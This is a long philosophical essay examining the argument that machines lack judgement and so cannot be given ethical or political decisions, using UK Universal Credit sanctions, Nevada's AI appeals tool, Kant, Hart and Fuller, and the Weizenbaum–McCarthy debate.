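# Do Machines Lack Judgement? The Case Against Delegating Ethical and Political Decisions to Algorithms

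## The argument from judgement, and the terms it uses

Governments, courts and armies use software to help make decisions about people, and many critics hold that humans must make some of these decisions because machines calculate and do not judge. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took this position in the 1970s, and the papal encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) takes it on lethal force. The argument from judgement, which underlies this position, has a simple structure, but some of its terms are ambiguous.

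Judgement, in its most basic sense, is deciding what a particular case requires when no rule settles it. Calculation is transforming symbols or numbers by a procedure, whether or not the system understands what they represent. Philosophers have added imagination, conscience and a stake in the outcome to the basic sense of judgement, and much of the dispute depends on these additions.

### A missed appointment

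Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it and requires many claimants to attend regular interviews. If a claimant misses one "for no good reason", an official known as a decision maker can reduce the payment, a penalty called a sanction.

No statute defines a good reason, but DWP's guidance for decision makers, *ADM Chapter K2*, provides a test, which is whether the facts would probably have led a reasonable person in the same circumstances to act as the claimant did. The official has to decide what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position, what the claimant did differently, and why.

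Two worked examples in the guidance show how the test works. Jeremy, who lives with his parents, misses a Wednesday interview because he confused it with another appointment around a bank holiday. Ada misses hers because she forgot. She is a single parent of three whose ex-husband has stopped paying maintenance, and she had just learned by letter that her electricity would be cut off. She spent the day telephoning the supplier and trying to borrow money from her parents. The decision maker finds that only Ada has a good reason for missing the interview.

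Jeremy and Ada each lost track of a date, and neither was ill or stuck on a train. Both had good attendance records, but this counts against Jeremy and in Ada's favour. Jeremy had come every second Wednesday for months, so he should have known. Ada's lapse looks like the result of a terrible day because she had always come before.

Part of the work runs on rules. DWP's *Fail to attend*, a set of instructions for jobcentre staff, lists reasons for missing an interview that staff can accept on the spot, including police custody of 96 hours or less, duty on a lifeboat crew, and a funeral the claimant heard about no earlier than the day before. Staff may accept three such reasons, but a fourth missed interview or any doubtful case goes to a decision maker. A program could check the hours in custody, but it would be harder to program a check for whether a claimant is "not in a correct emotional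 state to attend" after a death in the family. The list also has no entry for a claimant whose electricity is about to go off. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the law reform group JUSTICE proposes putting the list of good reasons into statute while keeping a discretionary category for any other situation the official considers reasonable.

Delegation means letting a system's output settle, wholly or in practice, a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. The management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum similarly write in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* that people say a computer decides when they take its output as the decision. In the simplest case, a program would process the record of Ada's telephone call and either cut her payment or leave it unchanged, without any official looking. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security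 Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that fall to the minister under the benefit laws the section covers, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

Delegation is harder to spot in practice. Nevada's employment agency planned to send transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals to a Google-run system, which would produce a ruling for a state employee to check. The Nevada Independent reported that the system needs five minutes for work that takes an employee three hours on average. The agency saves that much time only if the check is much shorter than the work it replaces. An employee who skims a finished ruling for ten minutes and signs it has probably not weighed the case afresh. So having a human in the process doesn't settle whether the decision has been delegated. It would help to know how often employees overturn a draft, and on what grounds.

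### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of automated decision follows hand-written rules. Programmers turn a regulation into conditions and formulas, and the computer applies them to each claim. Universal Credit already calculates awards this way. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit and access to justice* credits the automatic calculation with helping DWP to process nearly a million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic. A hand-written system could apply the jobcentre list to Ada, but it would find no match and either stop there or pass her on.

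To produce a statistical score, developers fit a model that predicts the known outcomes of past cases from the recorded facts, then run it on new cases. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing such a model to select Universal Credit claims for review, though staff still decide what happens to the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Another model flags child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down. The department estimates that this model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

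A score for missed interviews might estimate how often officials had accepted excuses from claimants like Ada. In the simplest models, each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so a good attendance record would have to move Jeremy's and Ada's scores in the same direction. More complex models let the effect of one fact depend on others. But they can only use recorded facts, and few databases include disconnection letters.

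Language models, the newest kind, learn from vast quantities of text to continue a passage, and further training makes them follow instructions. Such a model can take in the guidance and the note of Ada's call and produce a decision with reasons. Nevada's tool is of this kind. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, it works from hearing transcripts and documents and supplies its own analysis of whether to approve the claim. In an account published by NASCIO (2025), the association of US state technology chiefs, Nevada says the tool improves consistency while human referees keep their expertise for "nuanced legal interpretation". These two descriptions are in tension, because the referee's job is to decide whether to approve the claim.

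Much of the literature on judgement is about the first two kinds. Moser and colleagues write that an AI system cannot function without predefined rules or pre-coded information, and that values can enter its workings only as fixed inputs. This describes an award calculator exactly, a risk score fairly well, and a language model less well. A language model still calculates, using numbers that training fixed in advance, but nobody had to specify beforehand that a disconnection letter matters.

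### The argument in numbered form

Call the decisions at issue "D-decisions". The argument then runs:

1. D-decisions require judgement.
2. Machines lack judgement.
3. Whatever lacks judgement must not make D-decisions.
4. So machines must not make D-decisions.

Step 3 is the linking premise, and people tend to leave it out. The encyclical, for instance, moves from the claim that moral judgement is more than calculation to a prohibition with only a "therefore" in between. Without step 3, the first two steps only describe machines. Judgement is also not the only thing that can qualify or disqualify a decision-maker. The outside firms that run work programmes for DWP employ people who are able to weigh up an excuse, but the department gives them no authority to consider good reason.

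The conclusion follows from the premises if each word keeps the same meaning throughout, but it covers less than it may seem to. Sanctioning Ada involves deciding whether she missed the interview, whether she had a good reason, and how much money to withhold. Only the second question clearly requires judgement, so a defender of the argument could consistently let a computer handle the other two.

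"Require" might mean that decisions are worse without judgement, or that officials owe judgement to the person affected however the decision turns out. "Lack" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a machine fails to reach the decisions a person of good judgement would reach, which tests can check, or that it reaches them in a way that does not count as judgement. Moser and colleagues define judgement as taking account of social and historical context and of different possible outcomes, and they hold that it involves imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. On that definition, a system could give Ada the right answer, with sensible reasons, and still lack judgement. A system can also lack judgement about a case simply because nobody gave it the relevant facts, as can an official who has only half the file.

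"Must not" can mean anything from an absolute prohibition to a presumption. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), the philosopher Lisa Herzog draws on Hannah Arendt's political thought to criticise algorithmic decisions. She treats her criteria as giving *pro tanto* reasons, which count but can be outweighed by other reasons. She allows that speed may matter more in an emergency. A weaker "must not" might also mean that a system may draft or advise but not decide alone.

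The argument fails when "judgement" changes meaning between steps. Suppose someone argues that Ada's case requires judgement because somebody must weigh her circumstances as a whole, and that machines lack judgement because they feel no empathy. Both claims may be true, but they don't show that a machine cannot do the weighing her case requires. The argument would also have to show that weighing her circumstances properly takes empathy, or that she is entitled to an official who has it.

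### Ontological and contingent gaps

The word "lack" also leaves open whether the gap between humans and machines is permanent. The gap is contingent if it holds for present systems but could close as they change, and ontological if it follows from what humans and machines are, so that better engineering of the same kind of machine would not close it.

Herzog's paper has an example of each. She observes that artificial intelligence is domain-specific, and gives the example of a recipe generator from IBM's Watson. It can combine flavours in new ways, but it cannot recognise that the friends you invited are in no mood for experiments and that it would be better to order pizza and talk through their relationship problems. That was a fair description of a recipe generator, but a general-purpose language model can suggest ordering pizza if it is given an account of the evening, so this gap was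 contingent and has narrowed a great deal since 2021. Her other example is natality, Arendt's word for the human power to begin something new, which Arendt traced to humans being born. Better software cannot close this gap, because machines are not born, though it is debatable whether being born has much to do with deciding well.

Writers do not always separate the claim that computers cannot yet exercise judgement from the stronger claim that they never could. Moser and colleagues call their essay an ontological critique and argue that judgement and calculation rest on incompatible pictures of the world, because judgement assumes that values emerge while people work through a situation and calculation assumes that values are fixed beforehand. But the definition of calculation they borrow from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith refers to what "present-day computers" can do. Read literally,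 that phrase describes a limit that later computers might overcome. To support the stronger claim, they would need a reason to think that no later computer could revise its values while working through a case.

How long a ban can last depends on whether the gap is contingent or ontological. If it is contingent, the ban can be temporary. Parliament might reserve good-reason decisions for officials until a system agreed with experienced tribunal judges, on a few hundred old cases, about as often as the judges agreed with one another. Step 2 would then be false of that system, and the argument would no longer justify the ban. If the gap is ontological, no score on such a test would matter, and the ban appears to be permanent. Asking critics what a machine would have to do to change their minds is a quick way to find out which gap they mean.

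"Appears" is the right word because the definition refers to the same kind of machine, so a ban on computers as we know them might not cover a very different machine. Defenders of the linking premise also still have to show that what the computer lacks matters to the decision. For example, hardly anyone thinks the computer that works out Universal Credit awards is disqualified from adding up Ada's money because it has never had to pay an electricity bill.

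### Complaints that better systems could answer

Most public criticism of automated decisions concerns faults other than a lack of judgement. When DWP confirmed its trial of a model for selecting claims, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said that the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. IBTimes UK also reported that DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, and that by the Lab's figures only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy rates delayed the launch in that state.

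These are serious complaints, but better systems could meet them, at least in principle. A department can retrain a biased model or scrap it. It can publish its criteria, or show them to an auditor if publication would help fraudsters, and it can hold a tool back until its error rate falls. None of these changes would satisfy someone who accepts the argument from judgement. Herzog thinks her own concerns would stand even if every problem of fairness, discrimination and bias were solved. But part of her contrast between algorithms and judgement does depend on a fixable problem, because it rests on the secrecy of the criteria that companies build into their hiring software, and a company could disclose those criteria.

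The separation also holds in the other direction, since people who are fully capable of judgement make contested decisions too. In 2018 a human decision maker at the DWP sanctioned a man for missing a telephone interview, although the day after the interview he had sent in a doctor's letter about a stomach infection. The dispute went as far as the Upper Tribunal. Comparing how many mistakes machines and officials make would therefore neither establish nor refute the argument from judgement, unless its defenders say that judgement is worth having because it prevents mistakes.

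## Judgement as applying rules that cannot apply themselves

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that no number of rules could remove the need for judgement in the basic sense, because somebody still has to apply the rules. His argument supports the claim that decisions like Ada's require judgement. It is much harder to derive from it that machines cannot judge, though people often take it to show this too.

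### The regress

Under one rule, a claimant with a good reason for missing an interview keeps her full payment. To apply it to Ada, an official has to tell whether her reason was good. The guidance's reasonable-person test supplies a second rule, but the official then has to tell whether a reasonable person holding a disconnection letter would have forgotten the jobcentre. A third rule could list the emergencies that excuse forgetting, but the official would still have to decide whether the letter amounted to an emergency.

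A rule for applying another rule settles some cases, but people have to apply it too. If applying a rule always meant consulting another rule, nobody would ever finish applying the first one. People do finish, so at some point they apply a rule without consulting another. Kant calls the capacity to do this judgement. Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, describes it as simply being able to see that a case falls under a rule.

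Kant thought that judgement could be practised but not taught. A doctor or a judge may know the rules well enough to lecture on them and still stumble in using them. He thought that some of these people lack the talent and others have not had enough training on examples. He compared examples to a go-cart, the frame that supports a toddler learning to walk. The DWP's guidance also relies on examples. Its drafters explained "good reason" by referring to the reasonable person, then gave the examples of Jeremy and Ada.

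The regress shows only that the last step in applying a rule must be something other than consulting rules, but it leaves open what that step is.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher training a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier examples, but they also fit the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". She can explain what she meant by "add two", but he can misread the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do after training.

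For Kant, applying a rule takes individual talent, while for Wittgenstein it depends much more on shared practice. The legal scholar Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, stresses that on this view a community's conventions fix what words mean, rather than one speaker's use on one occasion. His example is baseball's two major leagues, whose umpires used to call strikes differently under the same rule book. An American League umpire who applied the National League's version would have made a mistake.

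Wittgenstein's version of the regress helps critics of machines less than one might expect. If applying a rule correctly means applying it as a trained community does, then a system trained on a great deal of that community's practice may be able to do so. A critic can answer that the system only imitates the practice without taking part in it. That may be right, but it is a separate objection that the regress does not support.

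### Fitting a case to a rule, and finding a rule for a case

Kant later distinguished two ways judgement can work. In determining judgement, a person already has the rule or concept and decides whether a case falls under it. In reflecting judgement, which many writers call reflective, the person has only the case and must find the rule or concept.

Stader (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, illustrates determining judgement with a football referee. The rule book forbids handball, and the referee must decide whether a particular arm movement was an offence or a reflex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* lists the roles Kant gave reflecting judgement in science, such as sorting natural things into species and forming concepts from experience. Kant also used it to explain judgements of beauty, for which there is no rule.

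An official might do something similar on a small scale. Suppose she has excused Ada, as well as a man whose landlord changed the locks and a woman whose child's school closed without warning. She notices that the three cases belong together and begins to group them as "household emergencies", a heading nobody had given her. She can then use the heading in determining judgements. Allison argues that ordinary judgements about the world involve both activities, because people have to form their concepts by comparing things before they can apply them.

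The regress concerns determining judgement. A machine could therefore get past it and still be unable to find a concept that nobody had supplied.

### A car, an ambulance and a truck on a pedestal

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) illustrates the problem of applying rules with an example familiar to lawyers. A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates, a bicycle or a toy car. Hart says that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Facts do not come already classified, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding the cases in the penumbra. Deduction cannot settle them, because logic shows only what follows if roller skates are vehicles. To decide sensibly whether they are, one needs some idea of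 what the rule ought to achieve.

Hart was answering the American legal realists, who he thought had spent so long on difficult appeals that they underestimated how often a rule is clear. The car is his example of a clear case. But Lon Fuller of Harvard, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), argued that even the car looks easy only because it would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that purpose was quiet or the safety of pedestrians. On his account, people always rely on the purpose but don't notice themselves doing so in easy cases.

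Fuller then imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Their opponents think it an eyesore and appeal to the rule against vehicles. It is unclear whether the truck falls in the rule's core or its penumbra, because a truck is as good an example of a vehicle as a car is, but this one will not make noise or run anyone over. Schauer thinks the example slightly unfortunate, since one could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the second man would be unfaithful to the law.

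Now suppose someone collapses beside the duck pond and an ambulance arrives at the gate. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so the gatekeeper has no trouble classifying it. But following the rule would be dreadful, so he has to decide whether to set it aside. Schauer cites an old parallel from the jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation and so breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets.

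The council could add an exception for ambulances on emergency calls, but it would not cover a doctor who arrives in her own car or a taxi driver who offers to take the patient to hospital. Here the regress is a practical nuisance for anyone who drafts rules or writes software.

Schauer, however, points out that legal systems can differ in how closely they hold officials to the letter of a rule, and he argues that precise wording is sometimes a desirable constraint. A gatekeeper allowed to admit any car he thinks deserving could also admit his friends' cars. So a legislature can have good reasons to want less judgement, and anyone who claims that a decision requires judgement has to argue for this separately for each kind of decision.

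### From "rules do not suffice" to "machines cannot judge"

The inference from the regress to machines has two premises: applying a rule to a case cannot always consist in following another rule, and computers do nothing except follow rules. The conclusion is that computers cannot apply rules to cases, at least not without a person to complete the last step.

This is most convincing for hand-written rules. A park program might read a field called "vehicle type" and compare it with a list. The comparison doesn't start a regress, because the circuits carry it out without consulting any rule about how to compare. But somebody has to look at what is at the gate and fill in the field. If it is a mobility scooter and the list doesn't include mobility scooters, the program is no more help than the jobcentre list was with Ada. It then needs either a person's judgement or a default, which may give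 a silly result.

Learned systems are different. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of photographs that park keepers have marked "allowed" or "not allowed". The model can then classify new photographs, although nobody has written down a definition of a vehicle. It still runs on a program made of exact rules, but those rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, and none is about vehicles.

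The inference therefore depends on using "follow a rule" in two senses. A person follows a rule by having it in mind and seeing that it applies, whereas a computer follows a rule when its operations conform to an exact description. Kant's regress affects only someone who must consult a rule and work out what it requires. A computer does not consult its program in this way, so the regress gives no reason to think the computer will get stuck.

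Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law* (2020) describe judges who look for what past cases have in common. If every vehicle so far has travelled on land, had four wheels and carried a person, these judges would let helicopters into the park and keep wheelchairs out. The past cases fit that rule, just as the numbers up to 1000 fit the pupil's rule. A model trained only on the keepers' photographs could easily make the same mistake. A general-purpose language model has much more than park cases to draw on, and it will usually admit the wheelchair and the ambulance, exclude the helicopter, and give sensible reasons. We would need to test it to find out how often it fails on stranger cases.

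The same argument would also apply to brains. A neuron does not consult a rule about vehicles either, and whether it fires depends on its inputs and its chemistry. If having parts that behave in a lawlike way ruled out judgement, park keepers could not exercise judgement.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts made the comparison precise in 1943. They treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not, and showed that networks of these devices can carry out logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, warns against reading too much into this result. The model keeps a few features of neurons and drops much of the physiology, so a match in form does not show that brains and computers produce their results in the same way. This warning is fair, but a critic who goes further and claims that brains do something no program can reproduce would need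 evidence about brains, which the regress does not provide.

Kant would have answered differently. Lee recalls his remark about the turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound. Kant thought that a creature whose every thought followed from earlier causes would be no freer than a turnspit, however complicated its inner life. On this view a brain, considered as part of nature, is no freer than a computer, and human freedom has to come from somewhere else. A Kantian can consistently deny on these grounds that machines judge, but the denial then rests on a theory of freedom that functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would not accept.

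### Has the judgement only moved?

Stader accepts that judgement and calculation are different in kind but thinks many critics draw the wrong conclusion from this. Because the two differ, Stader argues, calculation cannot replace judgement. People exercise judgement when they build a system and again when they interpret its output, and the calculation in between has no meaning or purpose of its own.

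He illustrates this with a recipe. A cook who reads "add a dash of salt" learns roughly how much that is from other cooks and from how the cake turns out. Someone who builds an automatic cake machine has to choose how much salt to add, when, and where in the bowl, and the machine repeats those choices in every cake. Neural networks need fewer explicit instructions, but people still select and clean the data, often set how many groups the network should sort it into, and decide afterwards what the groups mean.

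Stader concludes that people can use an algorithm's output only in a "prejudiced" way. He takes the word from the philosophical tradition of Hans-Georg Gadamer and Hannah Arendt, where a prejudice is a framework left over from earlier judgements that people rely on without examining it again. Such prejudices need not be bigoted, and everyone needs some to get through the day. As a remedy, he proposes that developers disclose the human choices behind a system, including the selection of data, and he considers the technical details less important.

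This helps an auditor know where to look, but it would not help Ada much. The people who chose the training data for a sanctions model judged what should count in general, and none of them considered her. If the model's output settles her case, either nobody decided what her circumstances required or the model did. Critics who say that machines replace judgement usually have this in mind, and they would object just as strongly if told that the judgement had moved to an earlier stage.

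Stader also argues that people revise their concepts as they go along, while an algorithm stays inside the framework of its data. Each run of a calculation is complete in itself, he says, but people judge knowing that the future is open and that they may have to think again. This description fits hand-written code. It fits a language model less well, since the model can take up the suggestion that "vehicle" is the wrong question and that danger to pedestrians is the right one. Lee makes a point that supports Stader here, which is that a deployed model typically uses its trained parameters without changing them, so a good exchange about ambulances alters nothing in the model itself. Developers may use the exchange in later training, but then they decide what the model learns from it.

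### Kantian readings of learned systems

Seo (2026), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, asks whether the outputs of neural networks have the logical forms that Kant found in human judgements. Kant sorted these forms under four headings. A judgement concerns all, some or one of its objects (quantity). It affirms something, denies something or affirms a negative, as in "the apple is non-red" (quality). It links two concepts or has an if-then or either-or structure (relation). It presents its content as possible, actual or necessary (modality).

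Seo points out that when a network outputs 1 for images with a human face and 0 for the rest, the 0 could mean "this image does not have a human face" or "this image has a nonhuman face", and the number alone does not determine which. A network that sorts pictures into cars, dogs and cats may reach "dog" by ruling out the other two, without any concept of a dog. Most networks end with a function called softmax, which converts their scores into numbers that add up to one, such as 37 per cent dog and 63 per cent cat. Seo also argues that this forces every output into the form of a judgement about what is possible, even where the right judgement would be that something is so or must be so.

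The point about bare classifiers seems right. A gatekeeper who only nodded or shook his head would be ambiguous in the same way, although one could ask him what he meant. One can also ask a language model, which answers in sentences that contain "all", "some", "if" and "must". Seo notes that language models also use softmax, but there the percentages apply to the choice of the next word. Even if a model gives the word "must" a probability of 99 per cent, the sentence it produces still states a necessity. Seo concludes, fairly modestly, that AI judgements resemble human ones in part of their function, but that this does not make them the same kind of thing.

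In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026), a philosopher in Rotterdam who trained as a computer engineer, contrasts a "Cartesian" machine that works by rules with a "Humean" one that works by association, and looks to Kant for a way between them. Recursivity, in which a process returns to itself to determine what it does next, is central to his account. According to *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, an interview with Hui, his earlier book *Recursivity and Contingency* began with Kant's reflective judgement as a forerunner of this idea.

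Roome (2026), reviewing Hui's book in *Book Review*, reports that Hui proposes a "Kant test" to follow Alan Turing's imitation game. A machine would pass if it could give itself a moral law; talking convincingly about ethics would not count. Hui argues that current systems fail because moral action needs freedom and a reflective judgement that cannot be fully calculated. Roome admires the book but objects that it places moral reasoning almost entirely inside one rational mind, when people acquire judgement slowly and in company.

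In an essay replying to Hui, Lee mainly objects that recursivity covers too many different things. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce an error. A language model produces each word from the words before it. A thermostat-like device feeds its output back into its controls. Each involves some kind of return to an earlier state, but Lee denies that any of them amounts to reflection in Kant's sense. A system can compare its output with a standard any number of times, but the standard still comes from outside the system.

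In *Reflecting-Judgement Day*, by contrast, Romčević (2025) finds elements of the way AI operates in Kant's reflecting judgement and in his figure of the genius, the artist whose original work sets the rule instead of following one. He does not find this likeness comforting, because it raises the question of whether AI can rival human inventiveness.

The comparison is partly right, because training moves from particular cases to a pattern that nobody wrote down, as reflecting judgement does. A model that grouped the records of missed interviews might well separate out the household emergencies before any official had thought of that category. Lee could accept this and still say that the developers set the goal of the training. For Kant, reflecting judgement also relies on its own principle, the assumption that nature is orderly enough for our concepts to apply to it, and a training objective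 chosen by engineers is a poor substitute for that principle.

But it is not obvious that Ada's case calls for a self-given standard. The official who decides it also applies a test of good reason that came from others, in this case Parliament and the department, just as a judge applies statutes that other people wrote. Lee might reply that officials can recognise the authority of a standard, or resign over it, and a model cannot. The complaint would then be about autonomy, which a machine could lack while still fitting the rule to the case perfectly well.

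Developers have themselves run into the limits of stated rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The approach resembles Fuller's idea that a gatekeeper who knows what the park rule is for can deal with an ambulance the drafter forgot. The document doesn't show whether Claude judges well as a result, and the model still has to work out which cases an explanation applies to, as it would with a rule. Lee's objection applies here too, because Anthropic chose the reasons and the model did not. But children also get their first moral reasons from other people, so a critic who presses this objection has to say what children later do with those reasons that a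 model could not.

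## Judgement as having a stake in the world

Children also live through the situations that the reasons they are given are about. A child who has heard why people should keep promises will sooner or later wait for someone who promised to come. Several critics of delegation think that this kind of experience, or the concern for the world that grows out of it, separates judgement from calculation. They disagree about whether a machine could ever have such experience or concern.

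### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It looked for keywords in each sentence, matched the sentence to a pattern, and rearranged the user's words into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who used open questions to encourage patients to talk. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA could ask how long she had been unhappy. When no keyword matched, it used stock phrases inviting her to go on. If she mentioned her mother, it could ask about her family, although nothing in the program represented what a mother is.

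The University of St Andrews' lecture slides *Joseph Weizenbaum* list the reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. Users wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

Weizenbaum learned from this that people credit a program with understanding on very slight evidence, so a claimant's feeling that a system had understood her would be little reason to think it had. People still react this way. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that in 2023, days after ChatGPT gained a voice, OpenAI's head of safety described having an emotional, personal conversation with it. But ChatGPT can do vastly more than ELIZA could, so it is less obvious that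 she was under an illusion.

### Tasks that computers should not have

The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, another set of slides, points out that Weizenbaum's 1976 book of the same title attacked only some uses of artificial intelligence, though it is often remembered as an attack on the whole field. The slides also retell a story from the book about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection was enough by itself, so they proposed scattering landmines as a technical alternative. Weizenbaum called this habit of treating moral questions as engineering problems the imperialism of instrumental reason.

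He distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to a procedure, from choosing, which takes judgement. He also thought people should give up two kinds of project. One substitutes a computer for a person in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The other has side effects that nobody can reverse or entirely foresee.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quotes his own statement that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His objection was that a computer would not gain its knowledge by being brought into human life, as a child does, so its intelligence would always remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. This gap is ontological in the sense used earlier, but it covers only part of what people do.

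Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* condensed the book into a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of human experience that language cannot describe. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathizing with them.

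The first of these premises serves as the linking premise, and Weizenbaum deserves credit for supplying one. But Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, found it hard to apply, because we sometimes want institutions to treat us as less than whole persons. His example was voting, where nothing about the voter counts except the vote. Nearly everything about Ada is likewise left out when the computer works out her award, and she would probably object if it weren't.

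The second premise has a different problem. Ada's dread on opening the disconnection letter may well contain something that no description captures, but the official deciding her case never had access to it either. He has a note of a telephone call, and many officials have never come close to losing their electricity. If he can still see from the note that she had a good reason, then the decision did not depend on the part of her experience that words leave out. Weizenbaum could reply that the official reads the note as someone who has at least been frightened, and perhaps short of money too. That is plausible, but then such experience matters because of what it helps him notice, and a language model trained on thousands of accounts of unpaid bills might identify much the same things.

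### The quarrel with McCarthy

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and named the field, once asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. He thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum wrote in his book that even asking the question was an obscenity. McCarthy responded in 1976 with a hostile review titled "An Unreasonable Book".

The two also exchanged replies to a draft of the review. McCarthy took the book to be claiming, among other things, that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans and that science had led people to a wrong view of life. Weizenbaum rejected both readings. He held that any system of thought, including science, gives an impoverished view of the world when people treat it as the only legitimate one. He asked McCarthy whether science was his source for knowing that his children were his own. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's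 Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy conceded the example and narrowed his claim to say that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge. The concession matters more than he let on, because an official's sense that a frightening letter can make someone forget an appointment isn't a scientific finding either, and she uses it to decide the case.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum's real disagreement was over psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings too harmful for the culture to bear. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential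 parts of the personality. He thought a computer therapist was premature, but asked why it would be immoral to try to build one under medicine's usual precautions for testing efficacy and side effects.

Part of this is a dispute about the word "cure", and McCarthy's usage is tidier. If a treatment's harms count against calling it a cure, researchers can measure those harms. But a trial could not detect the cultural change that worried Weizenbaum most, because treated and untreated patients live in the same culture. He had no evidence for that change, though, and ELIZA's users do not seem to have felt like objects. His secretary wanted privacy, which suggests she felt she was talking to somebody.

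McCarthy also offered a counter-example to the claim that different experience keeps computers from understanding people. He wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This shows that understanding can survive losing a great deal of sensory experience, but not that it can survive losing all of it. A deaf and blind child still has a body, gets hungry, and grows up among people who love her. Still, the example makes it harder for Weizenbaum to avoid saying how much shared experience is enough. People generally accept that a childless official of twenty-three can decide the case of a single mother of three, even though his life has been very different from hers.

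Some readers had more patience with the book than McCarthy did. The geneticist Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, a review he wrote for the New York Times, thought most of its arguments about the limits of machines were repeated assertions of personal faith. But he was persuaded by one idea, that compassion and judgement rest on knowledge that takes a lifetime of being human, of "having shared love". He added that we must hold the people we trust for ethical leadership to the same standard. Weizenbaum says much less about that in the book. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading it four decades after its German edition, finds it sweeping, contradictory, as McCarthy also had, and even backward-looking. But Weizenbaum was clearer than his critics allowed, at least on whether computers can be intelligent.

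### What Smith adds

Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judgement requires a commitment to the world, which a being could have without a human childhood. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, from the same year, defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to its situation. In his terms, computers only reckon, because they do not understand what their representations are about.

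Much of the book is about what a system would need to understand that. First, it would have to direct itself at the world. The entry "failed to attend" in a benefits database is about Ada because officials read it that way. Suppose a receptionist ticked the wrong box and Ada was in the waiting room. A person who finds this out will see that the entry has to change. Smith calls this deference, and Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, explains it as knowing that the world takes precedence when a representation fails to match it.

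Deference requires a system to distinguish things from representations of them. Smith's example is a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one instead. A person looking the other way would also miss the swap, but the computer cannot grasp that anything has gone wrong, because for it there is no difference between *this stick* and *whatever is in the slot*. The signals reaching it at that moment need not reveal the swap. According to Smith, people can keep track of the particular stick because their representations are accountable to things beyond their immediate causal reach, and a large network of social practices maintains that accountability.

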